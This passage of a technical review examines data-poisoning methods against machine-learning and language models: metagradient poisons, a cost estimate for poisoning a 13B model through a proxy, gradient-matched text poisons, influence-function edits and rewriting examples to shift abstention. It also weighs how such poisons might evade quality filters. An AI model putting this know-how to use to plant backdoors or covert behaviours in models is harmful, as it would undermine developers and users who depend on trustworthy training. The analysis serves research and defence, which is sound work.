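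The classifier's accuracy fell from 92% to 78%. The best earlier attack, Gradient Canceling, left it at 91%. That method picks a set of parameters that performs badly, then builds poisons whose gradients cancel those of the clean data at that point, so that training stays there. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* describes the improvement as an order of magnitude, which fits a loss of 14 percentage points against one. Losing 2.5% of the training images would hardly affect accuracy, so almost all of the damage comes from training on the poisons.

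The victim in that test used the metasmooth routine, which a real victim has no reason to choose. Engstrom and colleagues therefore also trained a model on the finished poisons with a standard routine. Its accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%, a drop of about 10 points, compared with 14 under the metasmooth routine. The poisons thus remained effective under standard training, but the attacker still knew the victim's dataset, and both routines trained small image classifiers.

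The paper doesn't report how much compute the attack used, but its plot of the attack's progress runs to about 800 outer steps. Boglioni and colleagues optimized the same number of images with REPLAY, using a nine-layer network, and 500 outer steps took 96–120 hours on one A100, or about 12 to 14 minutes per step. At that rate, 800 steps would take six to eight days on one GPU. That is little compute for a determined attacker, but the model is tiny.

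Boglioni and colleagues also tested whether images optimized on one network work on others. They wanted to check the privacy protection of a training algorithm. An auditor adds special images, called canaries, to the training set and then tries to tell from the finished model which of them the developer used. The more often the auditor guesses right, the higher the estimate of how much private information the model leaks. In every outer step, the researchers drew new starting parameters, a new data order and a new split of the canaries to keep the images from fitting a single run.

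They then used the canaries on larger models that were trained with added noise to protect privacy. With the weakest privacy setting they tested and models trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, one auditing procedure gave these estimates, where higher is better for the auditor:

| Canaries | Wide ResNet | Small vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Random training images | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| Mislabeled images | 0.23 | 0.18 |
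| Optimized with metagradients | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Optimized for a large gradient on one trained network | 0.97 | 0.50 |

The optimized canaries beat both heuristic kinds on a wider network and on a vision transformer, which has a very different design, but the advantage was inconsistent under the strictest privacy settings. The last row of the table shows a method suggested by a reviewer that takes less compute and does not differentiate through training. It did better than metagradients on the Wide ResNet but worse on handwritten digits and clothing images. An exact gradient therefore does not guarantee the best result when the images are used on another model.

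Canaries are also an easier test of transfer than poisons. A canary works if the model memorizes that one image, whereas a poison has to change what the model does on other inputs.

### The scale reached so far

Engstrom and colleagues applied metagradients beyond small classifiers. In separate experiments, they used them to select image-caption pairs for CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with text, and instruction-tuning examples for Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters. According to *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, the method greatly improved on existing ways of selecting data.

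Neither experiment differentiated through a whole training run. For CLIP, the metagradient measured the effect of data added at step 2,800 of 3,125, so the backward calculation covered only the last 325 or so updates. For Gemma-2B, it covered the last 150. The researchers also trained Gemma-2B with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones, making each saved state much smaller. No experiment in the paper differentiates through thousands of updates to billions of trainable parameters, so the claim that REPLAY handles billions of parameters and thousands of steps combines the largest numbers from different experiments.

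There is good evidence that metagradients are accurate at the sizes tested. Ilyas and Engstrom used them to predict how a model's loss would change if a random 1% of its training data were removed, then retrained without that data to check. The correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.97 for Gemma-2B, again with LoRA, and 0.96 for a CIFAR-10 classifier. Earlier methods did no better than guessing on Gemma-2B. The predictions became less accurate as the share removed grew to 20%. One metagradient is therefore reliable only for modest changes, so a poisoning attack needs many outer steps.

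More recent work has extended metagradients to new uses more than to larger models. *GUILD* (2026) uses them to estimate which recorded demonstrations help a robot learn a task, and *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (2026) uses them to generate training text. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), Chen, Golubovic and colleagues tried to reduce how many times REPLAY has to run. Their largest language model had 92 million parameters and trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories.

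The problem that Chen and colleagues address is less serious for an attacker. Tracing 1,000 separate predictions back to the training data takes 1,000 runs of REPLAY. But differentiation is linear, so one run can give the metagradient of any weighted sum of predictions. An attacker who wants a model to misbehave on 1,000 prompts can therefore average the loss over all of them and run REPLAY once per outer step.

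### What it would cost to attack a language model

No one has reported this attack on a language model's full pretraining, but a rough calculation shows what it would take. The figures below are arithmetic, not measurements, and rest on these assumptions:

- Training takes 6 floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, a standard approximation.
- Each update processes 2 million tokens.
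- REPLAY uses $k = 10$.
- The attacker takes 60 outer steps.
- Each saved state takes 12 bytes per parameter: 4 for the parameter and 8 for the two running averages that Adam keeps.

The middle column is for a direct attack on a model with 13 billion parameters. In the last column, the attacker uses a proxy with 600 million parameters and trains it on proportionally less text.

| | 13B parameters, 260B tokens | 600M parameters, 12B tokens |
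|---|---|---|
| Updates in one training run | 130,000 | 6,000 |
| Compute for one training run | $2.0 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP | $4.3 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP |
| Passes per metagradient | 6.1 | 4.8 |
| Compute for one metagradient | $1.2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP | $2.1 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP |
| Compute for the whole attack | $7.4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP | $1.2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP |
| Storage for every state | 20 petabytes | 43 terabytes |
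| Storage with REPLAY | 8 terabytes | 0.27 terabytes |

REPLAY largely solves the storage problem, because eight terabytes fits on a few ordinary drives, although the hardware must also move the states quickly. An attacker with more disk space could set $k$ to about 360, which would raise storage for the larger model to roughly 110 terabytes but cut the passes per metagradient from about six to three.

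Compute remains a serious barrier to a direct attack, which would take about 370 times as much as training the 13B model. The proxy attack would take about 60% as much as training that model once, so a company with enough compute to train a 13B model could also optimize poisons on the smaller one.

The estimate for the proxy leaves out the extra compute needed to differentiate each update. If differentiating an update takes three times as much compute as an ordinary update, the total rises to about $1.8 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, which is still less than one run of the 13B model. The two totals are equal at a factor of about four. Lower precision and faster attention routines would also let the developer of the 13B model run each operation faster than the attacker can.

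The number of outer steps matters more. Sixty matches the number of repetitions in MetaPoison, but the metagradient attack on CIFAR-10 ran for about 800 steps. At that number, the proxy attack would take about $1.7 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, as much as eight training runs of the 13B model. Most attackers could not pay for that, though some companies and governments could.

### What more compute does not solve

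A well-funded attacker can therefore afford to compute metagradients through a modest proxy model's whole training run. It is much less certain that those gradients would produce useful poisons.

The proxy's training has to be metasmooth. Ilyas and Engstrom report that smooth variants exist for language models but that finding one can take work. Their language-model tests fine-tuned models that were already trained. Pretraining from random parameters over 6,000 updates gives small differences much longer to grow. The attacker could use the three-run smoothness test to check whether a training routine is suitable before starting the compute-intensive part, but would still have to find one that is.

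REPLAY also requires every rerun to reproduce the original training exactly. The attacker can fix the random seeds and the order of the data. The arithmetic is harder to control, because computers round after each addition, and a large cluster may add the same numbers in a different order each time. If a rerun differs from the original, REPLAY differentiates updates that the original run never made. The attacker owns the proxy and its hardware, so they can solve this through engineering, though doing so can slow training.

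For text, the attacker must also turn the optimized result back into words. *Winter Soldier* (2025) shows one way to make tokens adjustable. It replaces each token with a weighted mixture of many tokens, optimizes the weights, and samples real tokens at the end. An attacker could do the same with metagradients, though sampling, like rounding, may cancel much of the gain. The CIFAR-10 attack didn't need this step because its optimized pixels were already valid images.

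The largest unknown is how well poisons optimized on the proxy would work on the victim. In the worked example, the victim has about 22 times as many parameters as the proxy and trains on about 22 times as much text. Poisons that make up 1% of the proxy's data would make up less than 0.05% of the victim's. To keep the 2.5% share from the CIFAR-10 experiment, the attacker would have to place 6.5 billion tokens in the victim's corpus. The attacker could optimize for a much lower share or a narrower goal, such as a backdoor, but that experiment tested neither.

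## Gradient-matched text in language-model pretraining

*Winter Soldier* (ICLR 2026) optimizes poisons for language-model pretraining without differentiating through the training. It uses gradient matching, which Geiping and colleagues introduced for image classifiers, and computes every gradient on one pretrained proxy model.

The goal is to help the owner of a dataset prove that a developer trained on it. The owner acts as the attacker and adds poisons to the dataset before publishing it. The poisons teach a model a secret, which is to answer a particular prompt of random tokens with a particular response of random tokens that other models would not be expected to give. The poisons have to teach the secret without containing it, because a developer can stop a model from repeating passages that occur in its training data, and such a filter would block the response if the owner had inserted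 it directly.

### The same idea in images

Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Data Taggants*, had already tried this on ImageNet. Their secrets were images of random pixels, each paired with a random label. They wrote the task as a bilevel problem, in which the owner alters some training images to minimize the trained model's loss on the secrets. They judged that solving it would take too much computation, so they used gradient matching instead, altering photographs but keeping their correct labels.

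When gradient matching was used to alter 0.1% of ImageNet, a vision transformer placed the secret label among its top ten predictions, out of 1,000 classes, for 87.5% of the secrets. At 0.01%, the figure was 5%. Adding the secrets directly to the training set gave 100% at both levels, so hiding them took roughly ten times as many poisons. The method also depended on a good proxy model. When the owner used a ResNet-18 as the proxy and a different augmentation recipe, the figure for vision transformers fell to 10% or less.

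### Matching gradients with text

The same three researchers, now with Mathurin Videau, adapted the method to language models in *Winter Soldier*. Let $x$ be the secret prompt, $y$ the secret response and $\theta$ the proxy's parameters. The owner compares two gradients:

$$g_{\text{adv}} = -\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x), \qquad g_P = -\sum_{q \in P} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(q)$$

The owner changes the poisoned passages to maximize the cosine similarity between two gradients. The first is the gradient that would come from training the model to predict the response after the prompt. The second is the gradient that the passages produce in ordinary pretraining, where the model predicts each token from the ones before it. Each secret has a prompt of 256 tokens, a response of 1, 5 or 10 tokens, and 64 poisoned passages of 256 tokens each.

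Wallace and colleagues dealt with discrete tokens by using gradients to shortlist replacement words, which they then tried one at a time. *Winter Soldier* borrows a relaxation that Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, used to fool trained text classifiers. For each position $i$ in a poison, the owner keeps a score $\psi_{i,v}$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary and turns the scores into weights:

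$$\pi_{i,v} = \frac{\exp\big((\psi_{i,v} + \gamma_{i,v})/\tau\big)}{\sum_u \exp\big((\psi_{i,u} + \gamma_{i,u})/\tau\big)}$$

Here $\gamma_{i,v}$ is random noise from a Gumbel distribution, hence the name Gumbel-Softmax, and $\tau$ is a temperature. The proxy receives the weighted average $\sum_v \pi_{i,v}\, e_v$ instead of a single token's embedding. A small change in the scores now changes the input only slightly, so the owner can backpropagate from the cosine to the scores and adjust every position at once. With a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, each secret requires about 800 million scores.

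The noise makes each draw resemble a random choice of token, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be chosen. As Jang, Gu and Poole (2016) explain in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, the weights concentrate on a single token as the temperature approaches zero and become uniform as it rises. *Winter Soldier* uses a temperature of 0.6.

After 200 optimization steps, the owner samples a token for each position, decodes the result into text and inserts copies at random points in the corpus. Sampling may lose some of the alignment. Guo and colleagues deal with this by drawing samples until the classifier misclassifies one. Checking a sample against a classifier takes little compute, but to test a pretraining poison, the owner has to pretrain a model on it.

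### What the models learned

The researchers trained models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters from scratch, the two smaller ones on 5 billion tokens and the largest on 10 billion. In most experiments, poisons made up 0.003% of the data, or 150,000 tokens out of 5 billion. The proxies started from different random parameters and trained for longer, on 20 billion tokens (100 billion for the smallest model).

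To test a model, the owner enters the secret prompt and counts how many response tokens appear among the model's $\ell$ most likely predictions, with $\ell$ at most 20. Because the owner chose the response at random, a model that never saw the poisons has a chance of only $\ell/V$ of a hit on each token, where $V$ is the vocabulary size. For the top 20, that is about 1 in 2,500. The probability of $h$ or more hits on $n$ tokens by luck is therefore

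$$p = \sum_{j=h}^{n} \binom{n}{j} \left(\frac{\ell}{V}\right)^{j} \left(1 - \frac{\ell}{V}\right)^{n-j}$$

The lowest p-value that *Winter Soldier* reports, about $10^{-55}$, is overwhelming evidence that the model trained on the poisons, but it comes from a small number of tokens. Inverting the formula gives the number of hits behind each reported p-value. The table includes pairwise poisons, a heuristic baseline in which each poison places one prompt token and one response token in otherwise random text.

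| Experiment | Secret tokens tested | Reported $p$ | Hits implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized poisons, 1.4B model | 20 | $1.1 \times 10^{-55}$ | 17 |
| Optimized poisons, 360M model | 4 | $10^{-14}$ | 3 or 4 |
| Pairwise poisons, 360M model | 4 | $10^{-4}$ | 1 |
| 135M proxy, 135M victim | 4 | $8.1 \times 10^{-4}$ | 1 |
| 360M proxy, 135M victim | 4 | $2.5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 2 |
| 1.4B proxy, 135M victim | 4 | $3.4 \times 10^{-11}$ | 3 |

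The last three rows show transfer between models. Larger proxies made better poisons for the smallest victim, although the difference was two secrets out of four. An attacker would usually want the reverse, a small proxy that works on a large victim. *Winter Soldier* reports that poisons also transferred in that direction and that larger victims learned the secrets more readily, but its largest model is only about ten times the size of its smallest. Poisons also worked across tokenizers. When a 360M victim used Llama 3's tokenizer, 59% of the response tokens still ranked in the top 20, although the formula for $p$ no longer strictly applies.

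Results for a single secret varied a lot. With a 360M-parameter model, a five-token response and 0.003% of the data poisoned, top-20 accuracy was 80% in one experiment and 25% in another. In the second experiment, increasing the clean data from 5 billion to 20 billion tokens with the amount of poison fixed lowered accuracy only from 25% to 20%, so the number of poisoned tokens seemed to matter more than their share of the corpus.

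The researchers also trained poisoned models on another billion clean tokens, and accuracy did not change. That text came from the same sources as the pretraining data, so the test is weak evidence about whether a secret would survive instruction or preference training.

### Simpler ways to plant the same secret

Direct insertion worked best for text too. In one comparison, *Winter Soldier* reports a smaller $p$ for the optimized poisons ($10^{-55}$) than for secrets inserted directly ($4 \times 10^{-15}$). But the second figure comes from a different statistical test, based on the model's loss, so the gap does not show which method taught the secret better.

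Heuristic poisons can also teach a model a text that no single poison contains in full. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) took recent passages of about 250 tokens, fine-tuned models on up to 2,000 altered copies of each, and tested whether the models could complete the originals. The models mostly failed when each copy contained only a short chunk of the passage surrounded by random tokens, but did very well when each copy had tokens replaced at different random positions. Even a model with 500 million parameters could complete a passage word for word after training on copies with half the tokens replaced. In *PoisonedParrot*, Panaitescu-Liess, Pathmanathan and colleagues (2025) report that their heuristic poisons were about as effective as 30 exact copies of a copyrighted text.

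*Winter Soldier* claims that optimization needs several orders of magnitude less poison than heuristic recipes. However, the only heuristic it tests for hiding a secret is the pairwise one, which shows the model just two secret tokens at a time. Liu and colleagues succeeded with random replacement, which leaves far more of the target in place, but they tested it in fine-tuning, so their results can't settle the comparison either. A fair test would be to pretrain one model on each kind of poison, with the same secret and number of tokens.

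### How well the poisons hide

*Winter Soldier* describes its poisoning as covert, which is accurate in two respects. The poisoned models scored about the same as clean ones on standard benchmarks, and in the examples the paper prints, they gave the secret response only to the secret prompt.

The poisons are easy to spot. The printed examples are strings of unrelated words, names and fragments with almost no grammar. According to the paper, they share no n-gram, or run of $n$ consecutive tokens, with the secret. Yet they repeat two- and three-token pieces of the five-token response many times, without ever including all of it. The optimization seems to have partly reproduced the chunking recipe. A filter that blocks only long copied passages would miss the response, and a developer who doesn't know the secret can't search for its pieces.

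The researchers tried two filters. A quality classifier from Nvidia marked every poison as low quality. They also measured perplexity, which is low when a language model finds a text predictable, and concluded that it would expose the poisons too. The perplexity they report, 8.6, is hard to reconcile with such garbled text, since fluent prose can score about the same. If 8.6 is the natural logarithm of the perplexity, the true value is about 5,400, which is more plausible. They do not say how much ordinary text a developer would lose by using either filter.

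Much of the training corpus came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages that a classifier had selected for educational value. The researchers inserted the poisons after that selection, so the classifier never screened them. They also included about nine copies of each passage in the 150,000 poisoned tokens used for a single secret. Removing exact duplicates would leave about 16,000 tokens, or 0.0003% of the corpus, which is below the 0.001% that the paper found effective.

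The paper acknowledges that it set no stealth requirement and relied on the size of the corpus to hide the poisons. Earlier methods did include one, with Bouaziz and colleagues penalizing visible changes to images and Guo and colleagues penalizing text to which a language model assigned low probability. Such a penalty could be added to the gradient-matching objective, but it would leave fewer passages to choose from and probably weaken the poisons.

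### Whether proof of use is an easier goal

Proving that a developer used a dataset is easier in several ways than installing harmful behavior. One advantage is that the secret prompt is random, so no clean text teaches the model a competing response. When Bouaziz and colleagues tested this on images, random-pixel secrets reached 87.5% top-ten accuracy, compared with 27.5% for real test photographs with random labels at the same 0.1% budget.

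The owner also only needs the right tokens to rank in the top 20 at their positions; the model doesn't have to produce the response. Five hits out of 20 would already give a $p$ of about $10^{-13}$, although a user would almost never see the response. A harmful backdoor, by contrast, has to change what the model writes or does in many contexts, and usually after further training.

Studies that use heuristic poisons show how much poisoned data an attack can require. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus, more than 30 times the usual rate in *Winter Soldier*. After clean instruction, preference and reinforcement training, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of triggered prompts. A simpler goal can require much less poisoned data. *Persistent Pre-training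 Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) found that 0.1% was enough for three of its four attacks, and that 0.001% was enough to make a model produce gibberish.

An attacker could put a harmful goal into the same objective by averaging $g_{\text{adv}}$ over many prompts that contain a trigger. *Winter Soldier* did not test this. In images, gradient matching became much weaker as the number of unrelated targets grew, though prompts that share a trigger have more in common than those targets did. Proving that a model was trained on a dataset is harder than an attack in one respect, because the dataset's owner must convince others that a model not trained on the data would fail the test. Choosing the secret at random provides that assurance, which an attacker doesn't need.

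### What a single gradient leaves out

*Winter Soldier* reports about 2,000 Nvidia A100 GPU-hours for all its experiments but does not report how much of that went into making poisons. Two hundred steps over 64 passages of 256 tokens process 3.3 million tokens per secret. Even if each step averaged 64 draws of the noise and differentiation tripled the compute, the total would be roughly an eighth of the compute for one 5-billion-token training run. Pretraining the proxy takes more compute. At the reported 32 GPU-hours for such a run with a 360M model, training on 20 billion tokens would take about 130 GPU-hours.

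Optimizing poisons for pretraining is computationally feasible when a single gradient comparison replaces the training loop, whereas an exact metagradient would need several passes through pretraining at every outer step. The owner could download a proxy model, although the researchers used one trained under conditions similar to the victim's.

As with images, the objective measures the poisons' effect at only one point, here near the end of the proxy's training, while the victim trains on the poisons throughout its own run. The objective also omits the clean data that follows each poison and may undo its effect. Even at the chosen point, the match is approximate, because developers usually train language models with Adam, which rescales each parameter's update, so gradients that point in the same direction can produce updates that point in different directions.

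To correct these errors during optimization, the owner would have to pretrain models on the poisons, which would bring back the outer loop that gradient matching was meant to avoid.

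## Editing existing documents with influence functions

An influence function predicts, without retraining, how a model's behavior would change if the developer gave one training example more weight or altered its content. It estimates how far training will move the model, whereas gradient matching only compares the directions of two gradients. Researchers mostly use influence functions to trace a model's output back to the training documents behind it. *Infusion* (Rosser, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reverses the calculation by starting with a chosen behavior and computing changes to the training data that should produce it. It makes small edits to documents already in the dataset, whereas fixed-text attacks on pretraining insert passages that openly demonstrate the wanted behavior.

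### From an edit to a change in behavior

Suppose a model with parameters $\theta$ has finished training on $n$ documents, and the attacker replaces one document $d$ with an edited version $d'$. The derivation has three steps.

1. Before the edit, the model is at a minimum of its average training loss, so the average gradient is zero.
2. The edit changes the average gradient by $\frac{1}{n}\big(\nabla_\theta L(d';\theta) - \nabla_\theta L(d;\theta)\big)$, so the slope is no longer zero.
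3. Further training moves the parameters by some amount $\Delta\theta$ until the slope vanishes again. A small move changes the gradient by $H\Delta\theta$, where $H$ is the Hessian of the training loss, and this change has to cancel the one from step 2.

Solving for the move gives

$$\Delta\theta \approx -\frac{1}{n}\, H^{-1}\big(\nabla_\theta L(d';\theta) - \nabla_\theta L(d;\theta)\big)$$

The inverse Hessian converts a change in the loss gradient into the resulting change in the parameters. For a given gradient change, the parameters must move further to bring the gradient back to zero in directions where the loss has low curvature than in directions where it curves steeply.

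The attacker also defines a measurement $f(\theta)$ that is high when the model misbehaves as planned, such as the log-probability of a wrong label for one photograph. The shift in parameters changes it by about $\nabla_\theta f^{\top}\Delta\theta$. If $d$ is an image and the edit adds a small amount $\delta$ to its pixels, the change in $f$ is about $g^{\top}\delta$, where

$$g = -\frac{1}{n}\,(\nabla_d \nabla_\theta L)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta f$$

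Each entry of $g$ estimates how much $f$ would rise if one pixel became slightly brighter. Apart from notation, the formula for $g$ is the same one that attackers used against support vector machines. It is also closely related to gradient matching, because without the inverse Hessian, the predicted change in $f$ is proportional to the dot product of the attacker's gradient and the change in the document's gradient.

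Projected gradient descent then finds the edit. The attacker moves $\delta$ a short way along $g$, cuts back any change that exceeds the permitted limit (the projection), recomputes $g$ and repeats. The product $H^{-1}\nabla_\theta f$ does not depend on the document, so the attacker computes it once and reuses it for every edit. A new goal requires only a new $\nabla_\theta f$ and one more product with the inverse Hessian, which takes far less compute than the repeated training runs a metagradient attack needs.

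The attacker can use the same estimate to choose which documents to edit. Rosser and colleagues ranked the training examples by influence and edited the 100 that most lowered $f$. On CIFAR-10, this worked much better than editing random images, the last images in the training order, or the images that most raised $f$.

### Approximating the Hessian

The Hessian of a deep network is too large to invert, so Rosser and colleagues approximated it with EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). EK-FAC ignores interactions between layers. Within each layer, it replaces the full matrix with a combination of two small ones, one for the correlations among the layer's inputs and one for those among the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, the two small matrices hold about 520,000 numbers instead of 69 billion. EK-FAC then corrects the amount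 of curvature along the main axes of this approximation. Researchers also add a small constant, called damping, to the curvature so that nearly flat directions don't produce enormous predicted movements.

The derivation also assumes that training has reached a minimum, which a deep network's training usually hasn't. Muñoz-González and colleagues had already raised this problem with the older attacks. According to *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, influence functions on neural networks instead approximate the proximal Bregman response function. *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions* (2026) defines this as the model's response to giving an example more weight while staying close to its current predictions and parameters. The estimate therefore describes a small change to an already trained model, whereas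 a victim who trains from scratch starts from different parameters.

Koh and Liang tried the attack in 2017 on a problem that avoids most of these difficulties. Their classifier only had to distinguish dogs from fish, and they retrained only the part on top of fixed image features. Rosser and colleagues recount that editing two training images flipped the label in 77% of cases.

### CIFAR-10: higher probabilities, fewer flips

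In Infusion's main experiment, Rosser and colleagues edited 100 of 45,000 CIFAR-10 training images (0.2%) to make a classifier assign a chosen class to one test image. They then took the classifier saved after nine epochs and trained it for one more epoch on the edited data. The probability of the chosen class rose in all 2,000 trials, by 23 percentage points on average. The share of trials in which the chosen class ranked first rose from 10% to 37%.

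The 10% at the start is there because Rosser and colleagues paired every test image with all ten classes, so in one trial out of ten the "target" was the class the model already predicted. The attack changed the top prediction in 547 of the other 1,800 trials, a success rate of 30%.

A rise in probability is a much weaker result than a changed prediction. On average, the edits raised the log-odds of the target class by 5.14, which multiplies the odds by about 170. If the model initially gives the class a probability of one in 10,000, an average edit raises it to less than 2%, and the prediction stays the same. The gain in probability averaged 23 points but varied widely, with a standard deviation of 28 points.

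Random noise added to the images had almost no effect, so the computed direction of the edits matters. But inserting copies of the test image with the wrong label raised the target probability more than the edits did. In their abstract, Rosser and colleagues describe Infusion as competitive with inserting "a small number of explicit behavior examples". They drop the reference to a small number in the version listed for the ICLR 2026 conference, which makes the claim stronger than the comparison supports. As in earlier work on concealed poisons, the main benefit of optimization is that no training example openly shows the wrong answer.

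Edits computed on a ResNet also affected a simpler convolutional network, and vice versa, though Rosser and colleagues call this transfer inconsistent. The effect generally shrank when they retrained the classifier for longer by starting from earlier checkpoints, and it was weaker in a full ten-epoch run than in the standard test. This is a bad sign for the attack, because training from scratch on the edited dataset uses the edited images in every epoch.

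Gradient matching had succeeded 90% of the time on CIFAR-10 against a victim model trained from scratch, with 1% of the images altered. Infusion altered about a fifth of that share but tested its edits under easier conditions, so their success rates do not show which method is stronger.

### Ciphers: amplifying what the model half knows

A Caesar cipher encrypts text by moving each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Rosser and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to apply whatever shift the prompt specified. They then edited 100 of 30,000 training examples to make the model apply a different shift. (The paper gives this as 0.03%, but it is 0.33%.) In one example with a 29-letter alphabet, the prompt specified a shift of 16 and the attacker's target was 9. The probability of the target shift rose more than that of any other, but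 the model still gave the correct answer a high probability.

Some wrong shifts were easier to promote than others, and the arithmetic of the cipher suggests why. Transformers trained on tasks like this often represent letters as points on circles, one for each of several frequencies $k$. In an alphabet of $N$ letters, when the correct shift is $s$, the circle with frequency $k$ supports the answer from a wrong shift $s'$ in proportion to

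$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(s - s')}{N}\right)$$

This equals 1, the same support as the correct answer gets, whenever $k(s-s')$ is a multiple of $N$. With 26 letters and $k = 13$, this happens for every even difference between shifts, but with 29 letters it never happens for two different shifts, because 29 is prime. A 26-letter model that uses that frequency therefore already gives some support to certain wrong answers.

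The results fit this explanation. With the 26-letter alphabet, the attack worked better when the two shifts differed by an even number, and with the 29-letter alphabet it was uniformly less successful. Rosser and colleagues conclude that Infusion mainly amplifies behavior the model has already learned. They also report that a wrong shift's loss before the attack correlated with the change in that loss (0.36 for 26 letters and 0.65 for 29). Those correlations account for about 13% and 42% of the variation, so existing tendencies explain only part of where the attack succeeds.

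### TinyStories: editing text

In the language experiment, Rosser and colleagues trained GPT-Neo-8M, a model with about 8 million parameters, on TinyStories, a dataset of 2.12 million children's stories with about 414 million tokens. They tried to make the model predict one animal where another belonged, such as "cat" in place of "bee". They measured the log-probability of the wrong animal minus that of the right one, summed over every occurrence of the right animal in a set of validation stories.

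Because tokens are discrete, they adapted a version of projected gradient descent that Geisler and colleagues had developed in 2024 for attacking language models:

1. Represent each position in the story as a set of weights over all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, with all the weight on the original token.
2. Move the weights a short way in the direction that raises the measurement.
3. Project them back so that they are non-negative, add up to 1 and satisfy a limit on how widely they spread over different tokens.
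4. After 30 rounds, keep the token with the largest weight at each position.

*Winter Soldier* also optimized mixtures of tokens, but it wrote its poisons from scratch. Infusion starts from a real story and replaces a token only if another ends up with more weight in the mixture. It replaced about 19 tokens per story, or roughly 10%.

Rosser and colleagues edited 100 of the 64,000 stories in the last 1,000 training steps and retrained the model on those steps alone. They ran this attack for 90 pairs of different animals. The measurement improved for most pairs, and the target animal's probability rose more than those of the eight animals that were neither the target nor the correct answer. This difference was statistically clear but modest. The target overtook the correct animal at only about 0.1% of the positions tested, so a user would be unlikely to notice any change.

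### Why the effect fades

Rosser and colleagues list several reasons for the weaker results on text: a larger model, much more training data, a less accurate influence estimate and discrete tokens. Their experiments don't separate these causes. The share of poisoned data probably explains little of the difference, because edited stories made up 0.16% of the data in the retraining window, compared with 0.22% of the images on CIFAR-10. However, the text attack had a broader goal, since it had to change the prediction wherever an animal's name appeared, while the image attack had to change it for only one photograph.

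Independent evidence indicates that the influence estimates are unreliable. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked them by retraining GPT-2-type models on controlled splits of the data. The examples ranked as influential were relevant on average but did not always contain the property under study. *Delta-Influence*, which presents a method for finding poisons after training, reports that EK-FAC and similar methods often can't trace a poisoned model's behavior back to the examples that caused it. If so, an attacker also has reason to doubt the estimates when using them to predict the effects of poisons that haven't been created yet.

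Part of the error comes from the formula itself. *Rescaled Influence Functions* finds that the standard method tends to underestimate the effect of removing examples when a model has many parameters relative to its data, even in logistic regression. In a deep network, the Hessian may have no inverse. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by sampling models near the trained one. Better influence estimates might strengthen Infusion, but an attacker would still have to turn them into text.

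Discrete tokens add to the error because the influence formula is most accurate for small changes, and replacing a whole token is a large change. As in *Winter Soldier*, converting the optimized mixtures back into single tokens may also lose some of the predicted gain. Here, this conversion happens at about 19 positions in each story.

Longer training is the hardest problem to assess because the experiments covered so little of training. The TinyStories retraining covered only the last 1,000 steps, or 0.3% of the roughly 298,000 steps that nine epochs take at 64 stories per step. The CIFAR-10 test covered a tenth of training, and the effect faded when the researchers extended it. Each additional update moves the model further from the point where the attacker computed the influence. Rosser and colleagues acknowledge there is no good evidence that current attacks would survive full pretraining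 or post-training.

### Whether the edits would pass a filter

Rosser and colleagues suggest that Infusion's edits could evade content filters because they often do not demonstrate the target behavior. Their sample story partly supports this. The attacker wanted the model to write "cat" instead of "bee", and someone writing a poison by hand would replace "bee" with "cat" in the text. The optimization instead removed "cat" and inserted "bee" and "hive". A filter that looks for examples of the target behavior could miss these edits.

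A filter for poor writing is more likely to catch an edited story, which is ungrammatical because the optimization replaces about one token in ten without requiring the result to make sense. TinyStories consists of short, simple sentences, so a stray word is easy to detect, whether by a reader or a perplexity filter. The same number of errors would be less noticeable on a badly written web page. An edited story still keeps about 90% of its original tokens, so it should look less suspicious than the poisons in *Winter Soldier*, which are garbled throughout.

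Editing existing documents also creates a risk of discovery that adding new ones does not, because anyone who kept an earlier copy can compare the two versions and find every change. The attacker must also be able to edit the documents that the ranking selects, which may belong to many different people. An attacker who can edit only their own pages cannot make that selection, and random selection was much less effective on CIFAR-10.

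### Rewriting influential examples in fine-tuning

Infusion uses influence functions both to choose documents and to decide how to change them. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, kept only the first use. They studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. For each of four open-weight language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, they used EK-FAC to rank the fine-tuning examples by their predicted effect on abstention. They selected 2.5% of the data from each end of the ranking and tried three changes:

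- **Deletion:** they removed the selected examples.
- **Upweighting:** they doubled the weight of the examples in training.
- **Rewriting:** they kept each instruction but replaced its response with one that declined to answer or, in the opposite test, one that encouraged the model to answer.

They retrained each model from the same starting point, with the data in the same order, and compared the results with those from making the same changes to randomly chosen examples. Deletion and upweighting had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, even though these are the changes that influence functions are meant to predict. Rewriting the selected examples reliably moved abstention in the intended direction, and by substantially more than rewriting random ones.

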